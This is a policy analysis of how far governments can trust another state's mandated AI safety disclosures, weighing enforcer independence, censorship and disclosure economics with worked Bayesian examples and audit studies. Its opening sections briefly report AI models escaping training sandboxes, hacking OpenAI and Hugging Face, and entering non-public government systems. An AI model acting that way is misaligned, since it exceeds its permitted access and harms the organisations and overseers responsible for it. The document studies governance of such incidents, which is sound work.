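# Regulatory Independence, the Rule of Law and Trust in Another State's Mandated AI Disclosures

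## Compelled AI disclosures and the foreign governments that read them

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish information about the safety of those models or file it with an authority. A mandated disclosure is information that a law compels a developer to publish or file about a model or about itself. The enforcer is the body that checks the disclosure and can punish a false or missing one. Depending on the country, the enforcer may be a department of the executive, a regulator that answers to a ruling party, or a prosecutor who has to persuade a judge. Customers, investors and journalists read these disclosures, as do foreign governments, which have no authority over the developer or the enforcer but still have to decide how much of a disclosure to believe.

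### What developers have to disclose

The laws mostly require four kinds of disclosure. A safety framework is a developer's written plan that states which dangers it will test a model for, such as help with breaking into computer networks, and what it will do if the tests find them. Test results report what those tests found in a particular model. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a model escaping the closed computer environment where its developer was testing it, and is due within a fixed time. A model filing is a set of documents that a developer gives to a regulator, usually before the public may use the model, and the public may never see it.

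In the United States, individual states require AI disclosures, chiefly California and, from January 2027, New York. The European Union requires them under the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against developers of general-purpose models. China's Cyberspace Administration, an internet regulator that is an office of both the Communist Party and the state, requires developers to file generative models before offering them to the public.

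A suspicious reader can check some of these documents more easily than others. A framework is a promise, and only the developer's later conduct shows whether it was kept. Others can repeat a test if they have access to the model. Incident reports are harder to check, because a developer that hides an incident looks from outside exactly like one that had none. The reader therefore depends almost entirely on whether the enforcer would have discovered a hidden incident and acted on it.

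### Why a foreign government reads them

A model built in one country can cause trouble in another. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also lists Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual records.

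An official in Canberra would presumably also want to know whether anybody would have caught OpenAI if the statement were false, and what would then have happened to the company. The answers depend on American law and institutions, whether or not a law required this particular statement.

The United States and China have gone furthest towards a formal arrangement for telling each other about such events. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which name the dialogue differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese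 State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The two countries had already held a first exchange that month within their trade talks, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The US-China channel for AI alerts arose amid distrust. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told them that an alert mechanism can begin without strategic trust, as long as both sides admit they are vulnerable. That seems right about making contact but less convincing about what follows, because the side that receives a warning or a denial still has to decide whether it is true. In a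 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could misread a technical event as an attack.

The channel also depends on domestic disclosure, though neither government has said so. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and much of what it knows about a private company's models must come from the company. Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the proposed system. A warning would therefore pass from the developer to its own government, which would decide what to send abroad, and both would have reasons to soften it.

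Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, argued in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, that China and the United States must first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one side fails to report. It argued that without notices, nobody would accumulate the cases needed to learn how the risks develop. The piece also relays the view of Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that federal cooperation may come slowly and that California could go first. This has some logic, since California already compels developers to disclose, while the federal government relies on a pre-release review that Welch calls nominally "voluntary".

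### The November round

As of 5 December 2026, it remains unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November as planned, or whether it produced anything. In the official texts, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", but the State Council promised it "in November 2026". Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* records that when a Bloomberg reporter asked about the date and participants on 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge.

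In the second week of November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the US and China would share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that China's public summary did not list these checks, and the governments had still not announced a date, who would staff the channel or a threshold for reporting.

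Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese readout, in which Xi calls for better communication on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The readout does not mention a dialogue round. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for that month. The round may have happened quietly, since Bessent was due to travel to China for the summit, or it may have been delayed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

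Abiri argued that the design has a gap, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The natural next subject is therefore what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. Safety frameworks, test results and model filings cover that stage, and a hotline does not replace them.

No international inspectorate is about to review AI disclosures on every government's behalf, so for now each government reads the other side's disclosures for itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

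### What the reader wants to find out

On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the agreement, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling a model means training another model on its output. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

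The dispute raises three separate questions, and a foreign reader of any disclosure may want to answer any of them. The first is what a firm did, such as whether Moonshot trained its models on the output of American models. The second is whether the firm's state makes its firms follow the rules, so that a company caught breaking one is punished and other companies notice. The third is what the state itself is doing, including whether officials knew of the copying, encouraged it or ordered it.

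A mandated disclosure is mainly evidence about the conduct of the firm that files it, and its quality depends on what the firm has to fear from lying. A long run of disclosures that includes embarrassing admissions, with penalties for late or false filings, is also some evidence of whether the state makes its firms follow the rules. A company's filing is likely to contain almost nothing about the state's own activities, such as a military model or an intelligence service's use of a commercial one, and the state can remove what there is.

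Reassurance, meaning evidence that lowers another state's fear of what a country or its developers are doing, therefore applies only to the matter that evidence covers. American officials could be satisfied with Moonshot's account of a sandbox escape and remain as worried as before about the Chinese government. Chinese officials could likewise read a scrupulous incident report filed in California and still not know what the Pentagon is building.

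### Independence, the rule of law and the party-state

An enforcer, such as a town hygiene inspector who can close dirty restaurants, has formal independence if the law protects the post from political orders and from dismissal at will. The mayor then cannot call off an inspection or fire the inspector for closing a restaurant that belongs to the mayor's cousin.

Actual independence is how far the inspector in practice decides against the wishes of the government or the inspected businesses. A reader can judge this from the inspector's record, by checking whether the cousin's kitchen has ever failed. Legal protection and actual independence often go together, but not always. A well-protected inspector may still give in to the government because they want a job at the town hall, and an unprotected one may resist pressure out of stubbornness.

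The rule of law means that published law binds the government itself and that the government can lose in court. Suppose a town council orders a resident to pull down a fence. The resident shows a judge that the council's own planning code allows the fence, the judge agrees, and the fence stays up. This requires a judge who can rule against the council and a council that obeys the ruling, but the council doesn't have to be kind or wise.

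In a party-state, one ruling party directs the government, the regulators and the courts. In the town analogy, a single committee picks the mayor, the inspector and the judge, and decides where each is posted next. The inspector may still be competent and strict with ordinary restaurants, and many of the closures may be sound. But if the committee wants a particular kitchen to stay open, nobody in the town has the authority to overrule it.

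A country can have the rule of law even if its enforcer has no formal independence, for instance when the president can dismiss the head of the enforcing department at will. A court may still strike down what that department does, but it is much less able to make the department open an investigation that the president doesn't want.

### Four questions about an enforcer

Labels such as "democracy" or "authoritarian" are too general to help a foreign reader judge how far to trust a particular document. Four narrower questions are more useful, and the same questions apply to the United States, the European Union and China.

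*Who appoints and can dismiss the enforcer?* An elected prosecutor, an official on a fixed term and an official whom a party committee can transfer at short notice have different things to fear. Whether anyone has lost the post after an unwelcome decision, and who controls the budget and staff, matter as much as the written rules.

Suppression is state action that stops or alters a report that a developer or regulator would otherwise have made. Every state lawfully keeps some secrets, so a foreign government reading the report needs to know who can order the developer or regulator to stay silent, on what grounds, and whether a judge ever reviews the order. The problem is acute for AI. Bessent presented the American proposal as a system for incidents that could threaten national security, which are the incidents a government has most reason to classify.

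A foreign government deciding whether to trust another state's mandated AI disclosures can check who hears appeals against the regulator and whether the government ever loses. A developer that can challenge a fine in court has less reason to write whatever the regulator wants to read. Foreigners can also count the government's defeats. An unbroken run of victories is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the courts favor the government or that careful officials bring only strong cases. It is therefore most useful to look at cases the government badly wanted to win.

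Employees, journalists, rival companies, opposition politicians and the victims of an incident may know something that the disclosure left out. Welch's essay for the German Marshall Fund links to Hugging Face's own technical timeline of the July break-in, so a reader abroad can compare the victim's version with OpenAI's. Some of these people can also provide outside verification, which is checking by someone whom neither the developer nor its home state controls. If they can contradict the official account in public without losing their jobs or their liberty, a developer that lies runs some risk of exposure even where enforcement is lax. If they cannot, a foreign government learns very little from the absence of objections.

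## How the enforcer changes what a disclosure proves

A developer's report that its model passed every safety test proves nothing to a foreign reader if a developer with a dangerous model would be just as likely to file it. Enforcement can make false reports riskier and therefore rarer, but a government can also use its power over developers to suppress true ones.

### When silence counts as bad news

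Economists worked out the basic reasoning for buyers and sellers around 1980. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside. The seller may label a box or leave it blank, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank box should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so writes the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

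Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that compels disclosure. Where unravelling works, a law against lying is enough, because sellers disclose voluntarily. A disclosure mandate is therefore most useful where one of the assumptions behind unravelling fails, and several of them fail for AI.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who can withhold any piece of data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. As Milgrom points out, the buyer must be able to check the salesman's claim that he has held nothing back, and few readers of a safety report can do that.

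Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer ran fifty safety tests and picked ten to publish, readers would be right to assume that the other forty results were no better than the worst published one. This is a good reason for a law to specify the tests.

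Silence is also harder to interpret when the reader doesn't know what the sender knows. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's product tests occasionally produce no clear result. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one. An AI developer can hide a hazard in the same way, since its silence could also mean that it never looked for one. If the law requires developers to test for hazards, they can no longer use not having looked as an excuse for reporting none.

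State suppression also breaks the assumption that whoever has the information is free to share it. A developer under a gag order lacks that freedom, unlike the seller in Grossman's model, who can always label the box correctly. An enforcer is also unlikely to punish an omission that its own government ordered. When a disclosure leaves something out, readers can therefore no longer assume that the developer chose to omit it.

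*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) models a ruler, a press and a citizen who is deciding whether to revolt. The press sometimes uncovers news about the regime, and the ruler sees it and can spend resources to suppress it. A citizen who reads no news becomes somewhat more suspicious but doesn't assume the worst, because the press may have found nothing. The ruler's best strategy is to suppress any story worse than a certain threshold and let milder bad news through. When the press is better at finding news, silence looks more suspicious, so the ruler censors only worse stories.

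So a foreign reader of AI disclosures could see a steady supply of minor incident reports even if the state had suppressed a major one. The model also fits a common form of censorship. Shadmehr and Bernhardt cite Tai's analysis of the Chinese government's directives to the media between 2007 and 2013, most of which simply banned reporting on particular events.

The possibility of censorship also hurts honest developers. *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024) finds that it leaves a good agent worse off, and sometimes a bad one too, because no one can be sure that an absence of bad news means nothing bad has happened. A Chinese developer with an excellent safety record would therefore get less credit abroad than it deserved.

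### When a developer has reason to be honest

Suppose the state doesn't interfere at all. A developer that cares only about money will still report a hazard honestly only if

*chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying.*

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that Grossman's and Milgrom's results depend on anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. That is a demanding condition. If hiding a hazard is worth $50 million to a developer and the penalty is $100 million, the penalty deters the developer only if the chance of being caught exceeds one half.

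That chance depends on whether the enforcer discovers the lie, decides to pursue it and wins in court. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and 90%, the developer faces a 27% chance of punishment, and the $100 million penalty deters only lies worth less than $27 million. An agency might have superb investigators and still fail because a minister won't let them investigate the country's leading AI company. A state that wants silence can also punish the developer for reporting, in which case even a very large statutory fine may not produce an honest report.

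Even an independent enforcer will find it difficult to discover that a disclosure is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between the disclosures a law requires and the means of ensuring they are accurate. The paper examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. Such a description is extremely hard to check by questioning the finished model alone. The model may have been trained on a book without ever reproducing it, and its answers can't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from consumers, data workers or vendors who know the description is wrong.

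The gain from lying also differs between developers. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a hazard in its own work. A public warning brings the laboratory a benefit *b*, because others can protect themselves against an accident that would hurt everyone. It also costs *k* to prepare, and it suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. If the rival speeds up with probability *x*, the laboratory loses *K*. It issues the warning only when

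*k < b − Kx.*

A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from a faster rival, so its *K* is larger and it stays silent more often. Ding's model covers voluntary warnings, but fear of the same loss would also tempt a developer to evade a mandate. A penalty that keeps an average developer honest may be too small to deter the most advanced one, whose hazards presumably worry foreign governments most.

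In Ding's model, over a range of values, a higher reward for reporting brings more warnings but also makes the rival speed up more often after each one. A penalty for silence should work in much the same way. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce the rival's reaction. This is an argument for letting developers file some documents privately with a regulator, although a foreign government then has to trust the regulator's account of what is in them.

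### A worked example

The effect of the enforcer can be put into numbers. Suppose a foreign official is 70% confident that a developer is safe. Let *d* be the chance that, if the developer is unsafe, someone finds the hazard and the developer honestly reports it. Let *s* be the chance that the state then suppresses the report. A true warning reaches the official with probability *d*(1 − *s*), so an unsafe developer looks clean with probability

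*1 − d(1 − s).*

Suppose also that a safe developer files a clean report 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in the other 5%. All these figures are illustrative.

The likelihood ratio of a clean report is the probability that a safe developer produces one divided by the probability that an unsafe developer does. Here it is 0.95 divided by 1 − *d*(1 − *s*). The official multiplies the starting odds of safety, 7 to 3, by this ratio to get the updated odds.

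If the enforcer is capable and the state suppresses no warnings (*d* = 0.8, *s* = 0), an unsafe developer looks clean 20% of the time. The ratio is 4.75, and a clean report raises the official's confidence from 70% to about 92%. If the state suppresses three quarters of the warnings (*s* = 0.75), an unsafe developer looks clean 80% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and confidence rises only to about 73%.

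In a country with excellent courts and no political interference but a regulator with only three employees (*d* = 0.2, *s* = 0), an unsafe developer again looks clean 80% of the time, and confidence again rises to about 73%.

| Enforcer | *d* | *s* | Unsafe developer looks clean | Belief in safety after a clean report (70% before) | Belief in danger after an admission (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
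| Capable, no suppression | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 92% | 87% |
| Capable, heavy suppression | 0.8 | 0.75 | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| Weak, no suppression | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 73% | 63% |

A clean report from a very competent regulator under some political control can be stronger evidence than one from a mediocre regulator free of all interference. With *d* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, a clean report raises the official's confidence to about 86%. With *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 0, it raises it only to about 82%.

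The two cases that end at 73% look the same from abroad but differ inside the country. Where the state suppresses warnings, its officials have heard about most of the hazards and can order the developer to fix them in private. Where the regulator is weak, possibly nobody outside the company knows about them. A foreign government that mainly fears an accident might therefore prefer the state that suppresses warnings, even though it should trust the disclosures equally little in both cases.

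A more hostile official, who starts out only 30% confident that a developer is safe, reaches about 67% with the capable and uncensored enforcer and about 34% with either of the others. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on how good a regulator is and still disagree on whether a developer is safe.

Admissions of danger keep much more of their value as evidence than clean reports do when the state suppresses disclosures or the regulator is weak. With the capable and uncensored enforcer, an unsafe developer admits a hazard 80% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time, so an admission is sixteen times as likely from the unsafe developer. It raises the official's belief that the developer is unsafe from 30% to about 87%. With suppression or a weak regulator, an admission is still four times as likely from an unsafe developer, and the belief rises to about 63%. If the state also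 suppresses three quarters of the false alarms, the ratio returns to sixteen, so admissions are rarer than under the uncensored enforcer but just as convincing.

This holds only if a developer has little to gain from a false confession, and an AI developer may have something to gain. Ding recalls that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, the warning comes with verifiable evidence, so a rival can question the motive and still believe the hazard is real. Vague warnings deserve less credit, as do admissions that a government extracts from a company it has already decided to bring down.

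### When the reader doesn't know how much the state suppresses

No government publishes its value of *s*. Suppose the official thinks it equally likely that the state suppresses no warnings and that it suppresses three quarters of them, with *d* at 0.8 in either case. An unsafe developer then looks clean 50% of the time on average, and one clean report raises the official's confidence that the developer is safe to about 82%.

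The uncertainty weakens the evidence more when the official looks at a long record. Suppose the developer files five clean reports, each based on a fresh test. If the official knew that an unsafe developer had a 50% chance of looking clean each time, five in a row would raise confidence to about 98%. But the chance is either 20% or 80% every time, since a state that suppressed the first warning would probably suppress the next four. Five clean reports therefore raise confidence only to about 92%, the same as a single report when the official is sure that nobody suppresses anything.

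A developer's admission of a hazard is also evidence that the state doesn't suppress reports, which makes clean reports from other developers in the country more credible. If one developer reports a hazard, the official's belief that the state suppresses nothing rises from 50% to about 74%. A clean report from another developer in the same country then raises confidence to about 86% instead of 82%.

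A censor who understands this could let a few harmless admissions through to make the rest look better. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, the ruler lets mild bad news through anyway, because suppressing it isn't worth the effort. The official should therefore give most weight to admissions that the government would have gone to great lengths to stop. It also makes sense to estimate *s* separately for different kinds of incident, because a government may have a strong interest in hiding that a model broke into a foreign ministry but none in hiding a chatbot's bad medical advice.

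### The law itself as a signal

Even a foreign government that believes none of the disclosures can treat the law itself as some evidence that the other state cares about AI accidents. Testing models, writing reports and paying inspectors all cost money, and a government that didn't care about accidents would be less willing to impose those costs on its own companies.

This idea comes from research on how states convince one another that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they take an expensive step up front, such as mobilizing troops. Both signals are informative because a bluffing leader would be less willing to send them.

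Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derives two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are incurred immediately, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. A state that builds bomb shelters, for instance, gets some value from them if it does go to war.

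In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied all four types of costly signal to AI. It classified public commitments to test models as tying hands, licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, long-term verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

That last choice seems doubtful for disclosure laws. Passing a statute costs a government little. The larger expense comes later, as developers run the tests and inspectors check the results year after year, so a disclosure law looks more like an installment cost. Quek points out that a sender may be able to stop paying installments, and that such a signal may need tied hands to back it up. A foreign reader should therefore give modest credit when a law passes and more after several years of compliance, and should find out whether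 anyone could stop the government from quietly abandoning enforcement.

Quek also ran experiments on how convincing people find these signals. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands improved credibility only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If governments react in the same way, a law that requires only a few pages of generalities from developers will not reassure them.

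Competition between states could make a serious law more informative. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that great-power rivalry reduces ambitious proposals for AI governance to minimal pledges. Its examples include the G7's risk reports on advanced models, which are voluntary so that no country has to handicap its own industry. A government that fears handicapping its industry but regulates anyway is giving up something it values.

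Some researchers have argued for a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's. China's leaders often call for international cooperation on AI safety, but American officials have little reason to take these calls seriously while Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. A binding law would be harder to dismiss and might help bring the United States back to negotiations. The argument is less urgent now that the two governments have agreed to a dialogue, but it is still relevant to how much each will believe the other in those talks.

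The same researchers think that such a law would serve the Communist Party's own interests, because an AI catastrophe would hurt China too. This makes the law a poor test of goodwill, but an American official doesn't need evidence of goodwill. It would be useful just to know that Beijing fears the same accidents as Washington and will spend money to prevent them. Similarly, in Ding's model, if the only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm everyone, then a laboratory that issues a warning must expect it to prevent more danger than it provokes.

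A Chinese law of this kind would bind the developers, but the Party could still order a regulator to ignore it. The law would therefore show what the leadership wants now without restricting what the leadership can do next year.

### Commitments a government can't easily undo

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signaling as alternative ways institutions influence states. A signal reveals what a government wants, while a commitment makes it harder for the government to act differently later, even if its wishes change.

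The classic historical case is England after the revolution of 1688, which the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast described in 1989. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, delayed repayment and dismissed inconvenient judges. After the revolution, Parliament controlled the public finances and judges became more secure. Lenders could now expect repayment even when the king would rather not pay, and within a decade government borrowing had grown more than tenfold. Economic historians still argue about how much of this the constitutional changes explain, but it is plausible that the crown became a better borrower because others could now stop it from cheating.

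In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied similar reasoning to regulators. Elected governments are tempted to abandon a long-term policy when an election approaches or an important industry complains. By giving the decision to an independent agency, politicians make it harder for themselves and their successors to give in, so companies and investors can plan around the policy.

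An independent enforcer of AI disclosures could commit a government to keeping suppression low. Governments have a selfish reason to want this. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, a ruler does better on average by committing to censor slightly less than the ruler otherwise would, because citizens then think better of the regime when there is no news. Without a commitment, the ruler decides about each story separately and can't resist burying the bad ones.

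A ruler might achieve some of this without a free press or independent courts, by delegating censorship to bureaucrats and punishing those who censor more than the rules allow. Shadmehr and Bernhardt doubt that this would achieve much. If news is bad enough to bring down the regime, the bureaucrats have a strong incentive to suppress it whatever the rules. A party-state could therefore perhaps commit itself to publishing moderately embarrassing AI incidents, which would be an improvement, but foreigners would still not learn about the worst ones. Democratic legislatures can also weaken a regulator or repeal its law, but they usually have to do so in public, so a foreign reader can revise the value of *s* immediately.

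### Are democracies more believable?

Many political scientists took Fearon's account of tied hands to mean that democracies send more credible signals, because voters can remove a leader who breaks a public commitment. But Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that party elites in many autocracies can also punish a leader who backs down. In her study of military disputes, other states took threats from single-party regimes about as seriously as those from democracies. Threats from dictators whom nobody at home could remove were less effective. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that the standard data on such disputes contained few genuine coercive threats. When they counted only explicit demands backed by force, they found that democracies got their way no more often than other states.

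These findings are a reason not to trust a disclosure simply because it comes from a country with elections, but they don't show that Chinese AI disclosures are as credible as American ones. Weeks's argument requires that foreigners can see that elites could punish the leader, which is hard in a secretive system. If no one in the Party can now restrain Xi Jinping, China is closer to the unconstrained dictatorships. All of this research also concerns threats, whereas a disclosure law is meant to reassure.

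Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is generally harder than coercion, partly because voters dislike a leader who backs down from a threat but may not mind one who withdraws a concession to an adversary. In experiments Yoder cites, breaking an assurance drew less domestic backlash than abandoning a threat, or none. However, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the prospect of such backlash can make assurances credible.

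American voters might well punish a president for hiding an AI incident from them, but they probably wouldn't for keeping the same incident secret from Beijing. If so, a foreign government can put more trust in disclosures that a developer owes to the public at home than in those one government sends privately to another, because the people who would be angry about a lie can vote.

Yoder describes other obstacles that apply to disclosure laws. A rising power has reason to cooperate while it is weak and may stop once it is strong. American officials could therefore suspect that China would drop a burdensome disclosure law if its developers overtook OpenAI and Anthropic. Reassurance is also risky for honest states, since most ways of showing restraint leave them more vulnerable. A rival can learn what a model can do from a detailed safety report, so an honest government may publish so little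 that a dishonest one can easily match it.

It can also be hard to tell which goal a cooperative act serves. China might pass a strict disclosure law because it fears a catastrophe, wants closer control over its technology companies, or wants to reassure Washington. Each motive implies something different about how the government would handle a dangerous model that was also useful to its army.

Patell and Guest consider the hardest case, in which a state's rivals fear that AI will give it overwhelming power. They ask how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use such power to threaten their survival, and conclude that sunk costs would work badly as a signal. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would willingly accept the same sunk costs and wait. A government with aggressive plans could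 likewise make its developers file flawless incident reports for years.

Intentions can also change. A state that is sincere today may have different leaders by the time it becomes powerful, and power may change what its current leaders want. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance is worth pursuing, because real governments don't know whether AI can deliver such dominance or who would get it first, and a rival with these doubts needs less reassurance to decide against an attack. Fear of accidents should be easier to ease than fear of conquest, since even a state that wants to dominate others has good reason to keep its own models under control.

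## Measured effects of independent and controlled reporting

No study has measured whether AI developers disclose more honestly to an independent enforcer. Researchers have studied similar questions about factory pollution, economic growth, city smog, company news and court judgments, usually by comparing official reports with an outside measure of the truth.

An inspector can lose independence to the factory being inspected or to the government. A factory that picks and pays its own inspector can influence that person, which economists call capture. A government can threaten to dismiss the inspector, order changes to a report, or write the report itself. These problems need different remedies, because paying inspectors from a public fund frees them from the factory but makes them more dependent on whoever runs the fund. A foreign government wants an enforcer that is independent of both the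 developer and the state, but the only randomized experiment among these studies tested only independence from the firm.

### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtier factories to file a yearly pollution audit with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for a false report. But each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost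 roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the rules, assigning each plant an auditor at random and paying the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

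Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the repeat measurements showed only 19% in that range. The repeat measurements ruled out innocent explanations for the clustering, such as plants cleaning up just enough to pass or the regulator setting a limit that most of them could narrowly meet.

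Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. The improvement can't be due to better auditors, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a clean report, which is how many times as likely the report is from a compliant plant as from a violator. Under the old rules, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors passed about 65% of those. If they also passed every reading within the limit, the ratio was about 1.5. Under the new rules, auditors passed about 14% of violations, and the ratio rose to about 7. If an official was 70% confident that a plant was compliant, a clean report would raise that confidence to 78% under the old rules and 94%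 under the new ones.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the sampled plants, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator never punished anyone.

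The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if no one checks the readings. A law that only requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor would leave out most of what the experiment changed.

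The regulator rewrote its guidelines in 2015 to require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists behind the experiment belong to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. The regulator wanted accurate audits and helped design the trial, which limits what the experiment can prove. If the regulator had wanted a particular factory to look clean, an auditor paid from an official pool would have had little protection.

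### When the government wants a better number

Governments compile their own growth figures and benefit when the figures are good. Satellite images provide an outside check, since places usually emit more light at night as their economies grow, and light is hard to fake. Martinez (2022) used these images to compare autocracies with democracies in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* The method assumes that, after accounting for other differences between countries, a 1% increase in light should accompany about the same increase in GDP under any type of government. It doesn't require light to measure growth precisely.

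The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House's ratings to measure how democratic each was, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher GDP growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

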